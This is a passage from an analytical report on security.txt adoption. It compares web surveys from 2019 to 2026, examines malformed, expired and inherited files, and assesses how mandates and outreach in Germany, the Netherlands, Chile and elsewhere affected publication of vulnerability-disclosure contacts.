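Over the whole study, Poteat and Li found files on 7,506 domains. This total includes every domain that had a file at any point while it was on the list, so the 7.5% you get by dividing it by 100,000 is not an adoption rate. In a typical week, only about 1,000 of the sites had a file.

Poteat and Li grouped the 7,506 domains whose files had identical content and found only 2,192 distinct files. Of these, 81% were each used by only one domain, but one file appeared on 2,025 domains, more than a quarter of the total. The largest groups belonged to Tumblr, Google and Shoptet, a Czech company that hosts online shops.

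Groups of this size can distort any statistic about the files. Among domains that stated a preferred language, 39% listed Czech, making it the second most common choice. Among distinct files, the figure was 1%. Nearly all the difference came from Shoptet's customers, whose shops shared the same text.

Hitch (2022) also looked for files shared by several domains in *Measuring Adoption of Security Mechanisms in the HTTPS Ecosystem*, the thesis behind Hitch and Bell's article. Some servers write a new Expires date for each request, so the dates in two copies of the same file can differ by a few seconds. Hitch deleted the Expires lines before comparing files. There were about half as many distinct files as domains, and the largest groups of domains sharing a file on 2 January 2022 were Google's, with 198, and Tumblr's, with 189.

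Poteat and Li treat the number of distinct files as a rough count of organisations. It is very rough because two unrelated shops on Shoptet count once, while a company that lists each site's own address in the Canonical field counts many times, although one team wrote all its files. The better number depends on the question. A finder with a flaw on a particular site needs to know whether that domain has a file, even if a hosting company put it there. As an estimate of how many organisations chose to publish a contact, 2,192 is much closer than 7,506.

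### Counts from 2019 to 2026

The earliest counts come from Helme's crawler. It found about 1,600 sites with a security.txt file in September 2019 and about 2,500 some time later, according to posts on HTTP Archive's forum. HTTP Archive's monthly crawl supplies most of the Web Almanac's data, and a reader had asked the Almanac to start measuring security.txt. The reply was that the crawl covered home pages and could not report on the file, and that a separate crawler would not be a priority for something so rare.

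In April 2024, URIports found security.txt files on 6,816 of the top million domains, or 0.7%. Its *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025) found them on 12,510, or 1.25%, an increase of 84% in roughly a year.

The Web Almanac's figures also rose quickly, from 1% of websites in 2024 to 1.82% of desktop sites and 1.72% of mobile sites in 2025. The 2024 figure is a round number, so the exact increase is uncertain. However, the number of files with a Policy line grew by two thirds between the two editions while the share of files with that line fell, so the total number of files must have grown by more than two thirds. (The 2025 crawl covered more pages, which accounts for some of that.)

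Helme's latest figures show much slower growth. Helme (2026) crawled the Tranco top million on 13 June 2026 and received replies from 819,002 sites. Of these, 9,927 had a valid file at the well-known path, about 10% more than in June 2022, which implies a 2022 count of about 9,000.

| Date | Survey | Sites | What it counted | Domains or sites with a file | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 to April 2021 | Poteat and Li | Alexa top 100,000, new list each week | Text in the right format, both locations | About 1,000 in a typical week | About 1% |
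| December 2021 | Findlay and Abdou | Tranco top million | Files valid under any draft, both locations | 4,864 | 0.49% |
| January 2022 | Hitch and Bell | Tranco top million | Text with recognisable fields, well-known path | | 0.5% |
| June 2022 | Helme | Top million | Valid files, well-known path | About 9,000 (implied by the 2026 report) | |
| April 2024 | URIports | A top million | All files, whether or not they met RFC 9116 | 6,816 | 0.7% |
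| 2024 | Web Almanac | Sites in the HTTP Archive crawl | Text files | | 1% |
| 2025 | URIports | A top million | All files, whether or not they met RFC 9116 | 12,510 | 1.25% |
| 2025 | Web Almanac | Sites in the HTTP Archive crawl | Text files | | 1.82% desktop, 1.72% mobile |
| June 2026 | Helme | 819,002 responding sites from the Tranco top million | Valid files, well-known path | 9,927 | 1.21% |

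### Why the figures don't form a trend line

Five of the counts in the table cover a top-million list and give a number of domains or sites. In date order, they are 4,864, about 9,000, 6,816, 12,510 and 9,927. Differences in method are a much more likely cause of this variation than real changes in adoption, and several of those differences are large enough to matter. If the counts formed a single series, adoption would have nearly doubled in six months, fallen by a quarter, nearly doubled again and then fallen by a fifth, and no known event explains such swings.

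The measured adoption rate depends heavily on which sites are counted, because higher-ranked sites are more likely to have a file. Findlay and Abdou's crawl found one on 1.6% of the top 100,000 sites and 0.49% of the top million, on the same day and with the same software and rules. Other studies sample particular industries or countries. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure in Chile, reports that earlier work found "low single-digit to low double-digit adoption outside the technology sector". Figures at the upper end of that range can be accurate for a group of large organisations but far too high for the web as a whole.

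Top-site lists also omit most of the web. Drupal, a free system for building websites, has an add-on module that creates the file. Drupal lists 8,997 sites that used one release of this module in the week of 1 November 2026, not far below Helme's total for the top million. A site can install the module without publishing a file, and the number fell to 5,261 two weeks later, perhaps because owners had moved to a newer release. Even so, many small sites that no ranking includes probably have a file.

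The surveys also divide by different totals. URIports uses the full million, and so do Findlay and Abdou, although nearly a third of their requests never got a reply from a server. Counting only domains that replied would raise their 0.49% to roughly 0.7%. Helme's 9,927 files amount to 1.21% of the sites that responded but 0.99% of the full list. Measured against the full list, URIports' 1.25% is about a quarter higher than Helme's result, even though 1.25% and 1.21% look close.

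Where a crawler looks has a modest effect on the count. In Poteat and Li's data, 18% of the domains with a file had it only at the top level, so a crawler that checked only the well-known path would have missed them. Hitch's scanner had checked only that path for a year when Hitch came across this result, and Hitch added the top level in December 2021. Helme still counts only the well-known path. The share missed may have fallen since the RFC came out, but none of the recent surveys gives a figure for it.

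How strictly a survey checks the contents of a file has the largest effect on its count. Only 560 of Findlay and Abdou's 4,864 domains had a file that met draft 12, the latest at the time. A survey that accepted only such files would have reported 0.06% from the same crawl. URIports counts every file and then tests it, and 19% passed in 2024 and 44% in 2025. The number of domains with a compliant file therefore rose about fourfold, from about 1,300 to about 5,500, while the headline figure less than doubled. The Web Almanac is more lenient, since 5% or 6% of the files it counts have no Contact line.

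Findlay and Abdou similarly attribute Poteat and Li's larger number of domains to a changing list and looser criteria, and mention files in that study that their own parser would have rejected. Both explanations fit the totals, which were 7,506 for Poteat and Li and 4,864 for Findlay and Abdou. But in the top 100,000, the stricter study by Findlay and Abdou found a higher share, 1.6% compared with about 1%. A different list and a later date could account for that.

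The effect of blocking is harder to assess. Many sites reject crawlers, and a survey will usually record such a site as having no file. Poteat and Li's crawler identified itself as Chrome, and Helme's connects from a US address with headers that imitate a common browser, according to Hunt's *Why No HTTPS?* (2021). Findlay and Abdou received about 46,000 replies with the code 403 ("forbidden"), which corresponds to about 23,000 domains at two requests each. If files were as common on those domains as on the rest, the crawl missed fewer than 200 files. It may have missed more, because sites that block crawlers may be more likely to publish a security contact.

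The share of requests that succeed can vary from day to day even with one crawler. Helme (2022), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2022*, warns that slightly more requests failed on the day of that crawl than in November 2021, which made some security features look less common than they were. That crawl is the baseline for the 10% rise by 2026, so part of the rise could come from the failed requests in 2022.

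A single company can also change the total by adding the file to all its customers' sites. Findlay and Abdou saw signs of this in contacts that pointed to the shop platforms Shopify and Salla, and Shoptet's effect on the language figures is another case. Helme describes the same effect with a different feature, a header that tells browsers where to send error reports. It appeared on 289,021 sites in 2026, and about 97% of them sent the reports to Cloudflare, which switches the feature on by default. If a platform with 5,000 sites in the top million did the same with security.txt, Helme's count would rise by half. Finders would benefit if somebody at the platform read the vulnerability reports, but the whole increase would come from one company's decision.

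Any of these factors might explain why the Web Almanac has the highest figures. Its sample is far larger than a million sites, so it includes many less popular ones, which ought to lower the share. Lenient counting and platform defaults would both raise it. The simplest way to find out would be to run two of the methods on the same list on the same day, but nobody has done this.

### What can still be concluded

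Comparisons are safest within one survey repeated with the same method. All three surveys repeated since RFC 9116 came out found more files the second time, so adoption has very probably grown since 2022. The rate of growth is unclear, because URIports found an increase of 84% in about a year and Helme found 10% in four years. Helme's longer series suggests that much of the growth came early, with the count rising from about 1,600 sites in September 2019 to about 9,000 in June 2022, weeks after the RFC appeared. This assumes the crawler counted the same way throughout.

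The link between a site's popularity and whether it has a security.txt file is the best-supported result. It appears in every survey that breaks its figures down by rank, although the surveys used different site lists and parsers and ran on different dates. The best figures for the top 100 sites are almost five years old, however, and may well be too low.

The overall level of adoption is also clear enough for practical purposes. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026), a study of vulnerability disclosure in Germany, reports that security.txt is still not widely adopted, and every count in the table supports this. Someone who finds the same flaw on 10,000 ordinary websites should expect perhaps 100 to 200 of them to have a file, and will need another way to reach the rest. The largest sites are much more likely to have one, so it is always worth checking when reporting a flaw to them.

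A new survey would be easier to compare with these if it reported which list of sites it used, the list's date, how many sites replied, how many had a file at each location, how many files complied with RFC 9116 and how many were distinct. Findlay and Abdou come closest to this. They published the size of each group they rejected, so readers can recalculate their result under other rules.

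## Malformed and stale files

The share of files that pass a validity test is a poor guide to how many reports would arrive, because a file can break several rules of RFC 9116 and still lead a finder to the right person, and a valid file can list an address that nobody reads. How much an error hinders the finder depends on which rule the publisher broke. If the contact is missing, the finder has to start again with another method, but misspelling the Acknowledgments field with an extra "e" hides only a page of thanks.

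### Files without a usable contact

In the December 2021 crawl, Findlay and Abdou's parser rejected about 900 files because they had no Contact field. This is a count of replies, so a domain with a copy in both locations counts twice, and a blank text page would probably fail the same check. Findlay and Abdou call these files unusable, which is right for a program that looks only for Contact but probably too harsh for a person reading them.

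Poteat and Li found 518 domains whose files lacked the Contact field in 2020 and 2021, 7% of all domains with a file. Of these, 92% had a line named OpenBugBounty instead. Open Bug Bounty is a platform where finders report flaws to website owners. All but one of the OpenBugBounty lines in the study linked to it, so a person who opens the file can follow the link. Only about 40 domains had neither a Contact field nor an OpenBugBounty line.

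Findlay and Abdou wanted a future version of the format to adopt the OpenBugBounty field, but IANA's registry still doesn't include it. Publishers don't need the field, because the same link works in a Contact line, where Poteat and Li found it on 24 domains.

Missing contacts seem to have become rarer. In HTTP Archive's Web Almanac, the share of security.txt files without a contact fell from 8% to 5% on desktop sites and from 11% to 6% on mobile sites between 2024 and 2025.

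Placeholder contacts are harder to detect because the files containing them still parse correctly. Findlay and Abdou found 56 files, 1.2% of the valid ones, that gave security@example.com as the address, which the publishers had apparently copied from the sample on the format's website. IANA reserves example.com for documentation, so no security team will receive a message sent there. A program running a notification campaign would still count these files as contacts. Any validator could catch the mistake by rejecting that domain.

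### Faults that stop programs but not people

The most common error in Findlay and Abdou's crawl, found in about 1,400 replies, was a line with no field name. In the replies that were genuine attempts at a security.txt file, the owner had written a comment without the # in front or, like Amazon, pasted in a bare web address. A person reading the file would not notice the error.

Malformed comments were still common the following year. *State of the Security.txt* (2022), a blog post by an employee of the software company Asana, examined the files of the 10,000 most popular sites that September. Most of the 737 files, including all of Google's, broke the rules, mainly because of missing dates and malformed comments. The author could still read the vast majority after a few changes to the code.

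Email addresses cause more trouble for programs. Poteat and Li found that more than a third of the domains listing an email contact, well over a thousand, left out the mailto: prefix. Findlay and Abdou found far fewer in their later crawl. They classed only 151 files under draft 04 or earlier, so at most 151 of their valid files can have had a bare address, and their parser rejected another 174 replies because of faulty URLs. A hosting company correcting one shared file could explain much of the difference, but neither study checked this.

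Some publishers break the format on purpose. Poteat and Li found addresses written like "security [at] example dot org", a common way to hide them from programs that collect addresses for spam. This also hides them from programs that send vulnerability reports.

Misspelled field names are harder for a program to notice, because it has to ignore any field it doesn't know. Findlay and Abdou found 1,843 unofficial fields in 1,362 files and sorted them by hand:

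| Fault | Number of fields | What a program misses |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled Acknowledgments, often with the British "e" | 857 | The page thanking finders |
| Misspelled Expires, usually "Expiration" | 333 | The date, so the file counts as undated |
| Another name for Policy | 293 | The rules on testing and reporting |
| Misspelled Preferred-Languages | 29 | The team's languages |

The policy errors are the most serious of these for a finder who relies on a program, because the policy may forbid the test they are about to run. The spelling of Acknowledgments has barely improved. URIports found the British form in 12% of files in 2024, including Google's, and in 10% in 2025.

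Publishers also leave fields empty. In Poteat and Li's data, 27% of the distinct files with a Policy line left it empty, as did a quarter of those with an Encryption line. These publishers probably started from a template and filled in only what they had. RFC 9116 requires every field to have a value, so a strict parser may reject the whole file because of an empty field that the publisher could have deleted.

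*RFC 9116* repeats the old internet engineering rule to "be liberal in what you accept from others". This is good advice for a program that delivers reports. If strict parsing fails, the program can search the text for anything that looks like an address and ask a person to confirm it. A survey that counts valid files has to be strict, which is one reason its results can understate how useful the files are.

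### Files written for older drafts

Most of the files that Findlay and Abdou accepted fell short of draft 12, then seven months old, for one of two reasons:

| Newest draft whose rules the file met | Files | Share | What kept it from a newer draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 560 | 11.5% | |
| 11 | 272 | 5.6% | Email-style date |
| 09 | 2,283 | 46.9% | No Expires field |
| 05 | 1,598 | 32.9% | A link that used http |
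| 04 or earlier | 151 | 3.1% | Old-style signature or bare address |

Neither of the two main faults affected the contact much. Nearly 1,600 files in the crawl had an http link, but only four had an http contact. The others used http for something else, such as a link to a policy or jobs page. An http link carries a small risk because someone on the same network could alter the page.

The 2,283 files without an expiry date were also usable. Parsers treat a file as undated if it uses "Expiration" instead of "Expires", so up to 333 of the files counted under the older drafts may belong to people who knew about the new rule but got the field name wrong.

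### How many files have a date

The Expires field has gone from rare to common in about five years:

| Survey | Files with an Expires line | Date already past | Date very distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poteat and Li, 2020–21 | 1.7% of domains | One file | Five domains, more than ten years ahead |
| Findlay and Abdou, December 2021 | At least 17% | About half of the dates in 2021 | A few, including 2099 and 2222 |
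| URIports, 2024 | 54% | 18% | 23% too far ahead |
| HTTP Archive, 2024 | 51% desktop, 48% mobile | | |
| URIports, 2025 | 55% | 13% | 20% too far ahead |
| HTTP Archive, 2025 | 75% | | |

The 17% is a minimum derived from the previous table. A file needed an Expires line to meet draft 11 or 12, and 832 files met one of those drafts. Some files under drafts 05 and earlier also had an Expires line, but the paper doesn't give the number.

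Some guidance has left out the Expires line. *RFC 9116 („security.txt“) an deutschen Hochschulservern* describes instructions that Eckstein, Rosenauer and colleagues emailed to about 160 German universities in March 2023. The instructions gave a Contact line as the minimum and didn't mention Expires, although the article lists both as required. A university that followed them exactly would have published an invalid file, but the emails did link to the format's website for details.

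Publishers who include an expiry date often choose a distant one. Of the few dates Poteat and Li saw, 83% were within a year, but by December 2021, 85.5% of the dates in Findlay and Abdou's crawl were between one and four years ahead, and others clustered around round years such as 2030. In 2025, the file published by the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, had an expiry date of 29 June 2099. The file is still valid, but its expiry date is too distant to help anyone spot an outdated contact.

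Other expiry dates exceed the recommended year by a trivial amount. *Update security.txt for another year* (Scherzer, 2025) renewed the PHP project's file on 16 November 2025, twelve days before it expired, and moved the expiry date from 28 November 2025 to 28 November 2026, which was 377 days away. Anyone who renews early and adds a full year to the old date will exceed the recommended limit, so a share such as URIports' 20% can include careful publishers as well as those who want to avoid renewing the file.

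### A past date is not a dead contact

A file can be called stale if it has no expiry date, its expiry date has passed or its contact is dead. These problems have different causes. A missing date usually means the owner wrote the file before the date was required or never read the requirement. A past date means nobody renewed it in time. A contact is dead when the mailbox, form or link no longer reaches anyone who handles reports, which can happen whether the expiry date is current, past or missing.

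The surveys measure the first two conditions because a crawler can read them from the file. None of these web-wide surveys has measured the third, which matters most to the finder. The closest figure comes from Poteat and Li, who found that 9% of the web links to encryption keys returned an error. Those links may break more often than contacts do, since a team can receive reports for years without anyone asking for its key.

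Poteat and Li also found that 14.4% of the sites with a file edited it over 15 months, and about a third of the edits altered the contact. That suggests roughly 5% of sites updated the contact details in their file in that time. It is unknown how many others changed their contact without updating the file.

A security.txt file can expire while its contact still works, as happened at GitLab, which makes a software development platform. *Bump the expiry, update thanks, and describe format of security.txt* records a change by an employee who noticed that the company's file had expired. The employee checked the links, found that they all still worked, and set a new expiry date at the end of the following year. Between the expiry and the update, a finder who followed RFC 9116 would have discarded a working contact. The same employee had made the previous update and saw no need to automate the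 job.

*State of the Security.txt* found only ten expired files among the top 10,000 sites soon after the RFC came out, and its author wrote to all ten domains. Most security.txt files on those sites had no expiry date, so they couldn't expire.

### Defaults that expire together

Findlay and Abdou found that the expired files in their crawl came in groups. Fourteen belonged to TechDay, a collection of New Zealand news sites, where one missed renewal probably caused them all to expire. Another 34 listed a contact at Moodle, which makes online course software, and seemed to be copies of a file included with that software.

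Moodle's *Update security.txt for 3.11 release*, a task in the project's issue tracker, explains how such a group can expire. Before each major release, a developer takes the expected date of the next one, adds three weeks and puts the result in every supported version of Moodle. For the release expected on 8 November 2021, the expiry date was 29 November. A site got a later date only when its administrator installed an update, so the file expired if the administrator took longer than three weeks.

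The second day of Findlay and Abdou's daily crawls was 29 November. If the 34 sites' files had that expiry date, as seems likely, they were current on the first day and had expired by the last. The contact had not changed, since Moodle was still there to receive reports.

Moodle later switched to the date format in the RFC but kept the routine. *Update security.txt for 5.1 release and related minors* lists a planned expiry date of 11 May 2026 for five versions. A site that stays on an unsupported version will not get a new date unless its administrator edits the file.

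The contact in an inherited file can be a bigger problem than the date. In 2025, a University of Oxford site for mathematics courses had the standard Moodle file, which linked to Moodle's own reporting form. That form is the right place to report a flaw in Moodle's code, but if the university had misconfigured its server, Moodle's developers could do little except pass the report on. The Canonical line also gave a moodle.org address instead of the site's own, so a finder who applied the rules strictly would not trust the Oxford copy even for a flaw in Moodle. Inherited files may explain some of the Canonical mismatches that URIports found in 26% of cases in 2025.

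An inherited contact is more suitable when the supplier also runs the website. *2026 the swiss security txt landscape* (2026) counted 880 Swiss municipalities with a file. Two web companies, i-Web and Backslash, supplied the files for 733 of them. These companies can probably fix a flaw in the site themselves, which a small municipality may not be able to do. But if i-Web let its template expire, 485 municipalities could have a stale file on the same day. The company could also repair all of those files at once, which a campaign aimed at individual owners could not do.

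Software makers can avoid the problem by leaving the file out until the administrator writes one. GitLab's *Allow administrators to provide public security contact information* takes this approach for organisations that run their own copy of GitLab. The administrator enters the text on a settings page, and the server publishes it at the well-known path. Fewer sites will have a file as a result, but somebody at the organisation will have chosen each contact.

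### Why the surveys disagree about validity

In 2025, 56% of files failed URIports' test for compliance with RFC 9116. HTTP Archive's Web Almanac for the same year reports that at least 25% of files are not fully valid. The two figures are compatible because the Almanac's counts only missing Expires lines, not other faults such as an unreadable date or an http link.

The stricter test explains only part of the difference, though. Both surveys also count missing dates, and those figures differ too, at 45% of files in one and 25% in the other. A year earlier the figures were close, at 46% and about half.

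The most likely reason is that the Almanac covers many more sites and picked up many new files with an Expires line. The share of its sites with a file rose from about 1% to 1.8%. If half of the old files and all of the new ones had an Expires line, the overall share would be about 72%, short of the 75% in the survey. So nearly all the new files must have had the line, unless many owners of old files added it. Such consistency is unlikely among thousands of separate owners but would be expected if a platform generated the files for its customers.

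The rise in URIports' pass rate, from 19% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, also needs some caution. Missing, past and unreadable dates together affected 68% of files in the first count and 63% in the second, and that five-point drop can't account for a 25-point rise. In 2024, URIports also reported that 31% of files broke the rule on line endings, but its 2025 list of common mistakes doesn't include that fault. If the company relaxed the check, many files would have started to pass without anyone editing them, and part of the fourfold rise in compliant domains would be due to the change in the test.

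The 2025 percentages also seem inconsistent. If 63% of files had a faulty date, at most 37% could pass the test, but 44% did. Either files with past dates can pass, or the percentages for past and unreadable dates cover only files that have a date. In the second case, about 7% of all files had expired, rather than 13%.

### Whether a compulsory date helps

Poteat and Li questioned the value of the Expires field because so few sites used it. They concluded that organisations thought the work of renewing the file outweighed the risk of outdated details, and asked whether the format needed another way to revoke old information.

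The 1.7% figure is weak evidence for this. The field did not exist when the crawl began and became compulsory only in August 2020, and fewer than one in six sites edited their file during the study. Most of the files had no date because nobody had updated them. The later figures of 55% and 75% show that many publishers will include the line once the rules require it and the templates include it.

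How publishers use the field supports the doubts better. If URIports' 2025 percentages are shares of all files, only 17% of files had a readable, unexpired date less than a year away. If the percentages for faulty dates refer only to files with a date, the figure is about 34%. Either way, most publishers have left the date out, let it pass or set it so far ahead that they won't have to renew it soon, as one would expect if they found the upkeep a burden.

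Foudil and Shafranovich defend the field on the grounds that no file may be better than a stale one. *State of the Security.txt* supports this view, calling a false lead much worse than no contact. The argument is convincing for dead contacts, because a finder who sees no file keeps looking, while one who has written to an abandoned mailbox may think the job is done and take the silence for indifference.

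But an expired file may still list a working contact, as the GitLab and Moodle cases show. By URIports' figures, about 900 to 1,600 of the top million domains had an expired file in 2025. If most of those contacts are dead, the rule saves finders wasted effort and some risk, but if most still work, it mainly keeps finders from using good contacts. No survey has compared the numbers of working and dead contacts in expired files. A crawler could do much of this comparison without writing to anyone, by testing whether the web contacts still load and the email domains still accept mail, and then sorting the results by date.

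The reason to keep the Expires field is that some owners forget about their files. An owner who knows that a contact has changed can correct or delete the file, so a separate way to revoke it would add little. If nobody remembers the file, only a date set in advance can limit its life. The contact in an expired file may still work, so it is best for the finder to confirm it by another route before sending any details.

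Findlay and Abdou wanted stricter rules. They advised expiry dates no more than six months ahead, partly to keep pace with the drafts, but that reason no longer applied once the RFC was published. They also wanted to make Preferred-Languages and Canonical compulsory. Experience with Expires is a reason not to, since a quarter to nearly half of files still lack it years after the drafts made it compulsory. Canonical would probably do worse, because about a quarter of the publishers who use it voluntarily get the address wrong.

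## What makes organisations publish a file

An organisation usually publishes security.txt because it expects a law to require a reporting channel, because a government rule names the file, because somebody asked for one, or because the company that runs its website added one automatically. Researchers and public bodies have counted files before and after several of these pushes, and the gains range from half a percentage point to more than sixty:

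| Push | Who | Share with a file before | Share after | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected EU law | Germany's 40 DAX companies | 25% (spring 2023) | 87.5% (January 2025) | None |
| Government standards list | 2,332 Dutch government domains | 24% (January 2023) | About 46% (August 2024) | None |
| One email | 322 German universities without a file | 0% | 6.5% after 100 days | About 80 universities, none of which adopted |
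| Optional tools for hosting customers | All .nl domains | 2.2% (January 2024) | 2.66% (October 2024) | None |

Only the email trial had a control group. The other rows show the increase after a push, some of which would probably have happened anyway. Automatic files are missing from the table because nobody has published a before-and-after count for them, although one such file appeared on more than 2,000 domains.

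### Germany's largest companies

*Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* covers the 40 companies in the DAX, the stock index of Germany's most valuable listed companies. Neef, Schlunke and Hennig studied them between 30 April and 15 May 2023 and again on 24 January 2025. Each time, they checked one website per company for security.txt at both locations. They also searched the site and Google for a disclosure programme, meaning a public process for receiving vulnerability reports, and read only the first page of search results.

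Alongside the counts, Neef and colleagues asked the companies about their reasons. In 2023 they contacted each company up to four times: an email to the address in its legal notice, a reminder a week later, an email to its security team and finally a letter with a stamped return envelope. They suspected that the length of the 13-question questionnaire had put companies off, so in January 2025 they cut it to five questions and wrote to press offices.

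| What the company had | Spring 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| security.txt and a programme | 9 | 27 |
| security.txt only | 1 | 8 |
| A programme only | 10 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 3 |

The number of files rose from 10 to 35, while the number of programmes rose only from 19 to 29. Seventeen of the new files came from companies that had offered no channel in 2023, and seven of those companies still had no programme in 2025. One respondent explained that it put up a security.txt file while it coordinated the many departments that had to be involved before it could launch a programme.

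That respondent said its main goal was to comply with two EU laws. The NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity duties for companies in important sectors, and member states had until 17 October 2024 to turn it into national law. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital components. It came into force in December 2024, and its duties start 21 to 36 months later. Neither law requires security.txt, and Germany had not yet adopted its NIS2 legislation when the study ended. If the laws caused the increase, the companies acted before their obligations took effect.

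The questionnaires are weak evidence that EU rules led organisations to publish a file. Only eight companies answered, five in 2023 and three in 2025. Six mentioned better security, three mentioned trust or reputation, and two mentioned legal compliance. Neef and colleagues conclude that writing the EU rules into national law appears to be the most effective motivator, but these answers can't support that ranking. The 2025 questionnaire also listed "legal requirements" among its sample reasons for starting a programme, which the 2023 version did not.

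The timing is somewhat better evidence, because adoption more than tripled in 21 months among companies that could have published a file years earlier. But RFC 9116 was only a year old at the first count, and adoption was also growing on the wider web, where URIports' count nearly doubled in about a year.

The survey itself may have prompted some companies to publish a file, and Neef and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. They contacted every company in the index, so there is no uncontacted group for comparison. The university trial described below gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. About 6.5% of the universities that received an email adopted the file. At that rate, the 30 DAX companies without a file would have published about two, not 25. Large companies may respond more readily than universities, but a response rate thirteen times as high is unlikely, especially since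 the email to universities explicitly encouraged adoption and the DAX questionnaire only asked questions.

The count also covers only one website per company, so it doesn't show that 87.5% of these companies' websites have a file.

### The Dutch standards list

The Netherlands has the most detailed compliance figures of any country with a rule on security.txt. Forum Standaardisatie, which selects open standards for the Dutch public sector, added the file to its "comply or explain" list on 25 May 2023. The listing obliges central government, provinces, municipalities and water boards to use it, according to the forum's *security.txt mandatory for Dutch government*. The forum's *Forumadvies security.txt* (2023) had proposed covering every system that the public can reach over http or https.

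The Forum measures government domains every six months with the Internet.nl test. Forum Standaardisatie's *Oplegnotitie open standaarden, adoptie* (2024) follows one set of domains from before the listing to more than a year after it. The figures count only valid files:

| Type of body (number of domains) | January 2023 | July 2023 | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government (1,556) | 31% | 43% | 50% | 50% |
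| Municipalities (370) | 8% | 27% | 60% | 54% |
| Joint bodies set up by local authorities (352) | 8% | 13% | 18% | 22% |
| Water boards (30) | 7% | 47% | 57% | 56% |
| Provinces (24) | 0% | 42% | 50% | 48% |
| Official total (2,332) | 24% | 37% | 47% | 50% |

The last total looks like a mistake, because the five rows for August 2024 combine to about 46%. Somebody may have copied the 50% that the same document correctly gives for a larger set of 12,198 domains. If the total is about 46%, adoption nearly doubled between January 2023 and February 2024 and then stopped growing.

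The listing probably caused much of the early rise. The share of municipalities with a file rose from 8% to 60% in 13 months, while only 2.2% of all .nl domains had one. But the Internet.nl test was also new, and the national cybersecurity centre published guidance in March 2023, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from the rule and how much from the help that came with it. Central government had reached 31% before the listing.

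Forum Standaardisatie attributes much of the later dip among municipalities, provinces and water boards to files that had passed their Expires date. Each local body has to track its own date, whereas central government can use a shared file that the cybersecurity centre maintains. A country that copies the Dutch rule could avoid part of this problem by offering local bodies a shared file too, as long as someone forwards the reports to the right body.

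The rule also lacked a deadline for security.txt in 2024, although Dutch government bodies agree on target dates for some listed standards. RPKI, which protects internet traffic from being diverted to the wrong network, had a deadline at the end of 2024, and by the middle of that year it was in full use on 93% of government websites. The deadline can't explain the whole difference in adoption, because a network operator can switch on RPKI for many websites at once.

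The "explain" half of the rule also puts little pressure on anyone. De Groot (2025), in *Monitor Open Standaarden 2025*, reviewed how Dutch public bodies apply the whole list and found that no ministry explained in its annual report why it had departed from it. For the same review, experts examined 68 government IT tenders from 2024 and judged security.txt relevant to 50. Buyers had asked for it in seven of those 50 (14%), compared with 51% for all relevant standards taken together. This was the first year the review included security.txt, so some buyers may not have known about the rule.

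Kim van der Veen of the Digital Trust Center, a Dutch government service that warns companies about security problems, expected the listing to force suppliers with government clients to support the file. But if six out of seven relevant tenders don't mention the file, most suppliers can win the contract without supporting it.

### The United States, Australia and a misleading comparison

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, came close to requiring the file. In late 2019 it published a draft directive on vulnerability disclosure for federal civilian agencies. Its lead author, Cameron, told the IETF's mailing list that the directive would instruct agencies to use security.txt. Cameron wrote that CISA could have invented its own format, but security.txt already existed and had a fair number of users.

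The final version of Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which CISA (2020) issued on 2 September 2020, requires agencies to publish a disclosure policy and maintain a process to support it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that agencies had 180 days to put the policy on a public web page. An agency can do this without publishing security.txt, so compliance with the directive does not measure how many agencies have the file. Requiring security.txt at that point would have tied agencies to a format that was still changing.

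CISA later included the file in its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a set of voluntary measures for operators of critical infrastructure. Radesky and Kennelley, two CISA staff members, explain in *security.txt: A Simple File with Big Value* that the choice was partly practical. CISA warns organisations whose systems have flaws that ransomware gangs exploit, and its staff lose time on repeated calls and emails when they can't find the right contact. Radesky and Kennelley recommend the file to all organisations. CISA announced a revised set of goals on 10 December 2025 in *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*, so anyone who cites the security.txt goal should specify the version.

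Australia's Information Security Manual, the government's catalogue of security measures, names the file more directly: control ISM-1717 calls for security.txt on an organisation's internet-facing domains. There appears to be no public count of files from before and after either the Australian control or the American goals, so their effect is unknown.

People who argue for a national mandate may come across much higher figures that actually measure email authentication, the settings that help stop outsiders from forging an organisation's email. *The Coverage Gap* presents these figures as the share of organisations with a disclosure contact, and credits binding rules for rates of over 99% in the US federal government and the British public sector, over 95% in Dutch central government and over 90% in Denmark. In August 2024, only about half of Dutch central government domains had a valid security.txt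 file. The figures do suggest that mandates can work for a technical setting with a deadline, but they don't cover security.txt.

### Sectors where few have adopted it

The Chilean data in *The Coverage Gap* are much sounder, because they come from a program that requested the file from nearly all of the 915 operators that the government had designated as vital. In May 2026, 16 of them (1.7%) had one. None of the four major banks or the two main telecommunications companies did. About a third of the 16 were Chilean sites of foreign technology companies that had inherited the file from their parent, so the decision to publish was made abroad.

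Chile had a cybersecurity law in force throughout this time, and an official instruction for operators to appoint a cybersecurity delegate whom the public can reach. Operators may be meeting that duty another way. They had also been designated for only five months, and some of their duties were not due until mid-2026. Still, the Chilean result is a reason for caution about the German case, where a general law seems to have been enough. DAX companies are large, and half of them already had some channel for reports in 2023.

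Size alone doesn't explain adoption either. *Most IT companies fail to serve security.txt for RFC 9116 in 2025* (2025) reports on 50 companies that use libexpat, a free software library for reading XML files, in their hardware. The author had tried to warn such companies about a security issue in April 2024 but struggled to find contacts and gave up on one of them. A year later, 39 of the 50 (78%) had no file, including Intel, HP, Sony, Panasonic and Ford. The 11 with a file included Bosch, Cisco, Dell and Siemens.

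The list is the author's own and incomplete, so 78% is not an estimate for hardware makers in general. Some of the 39 may also have a reporting page elsewhere on their sites. In the DAX study, 10 of the 19 companies with a programme in 2023 had no security.txt, which suggests that many security teams either hadn't heard of the file or saw no need for it. The 50 hardware makers would be worth checking again, because the Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of connected products and its first duties took effect in September 2026.

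### What one email can do

German universities started from a similarly low level, with 20 out of 420 having a file in March 2023. Eckstein and colleagues used them for the only randomised trial of ways to increase adoption. They divided the universities without a file into five groups of about 80, balanced by federal state, type and size. One group received nothing. The other four received an email that introduced the standard, said that it took only a few minutes to set up and pointed out that the university had no file. The emails differed in what came next:

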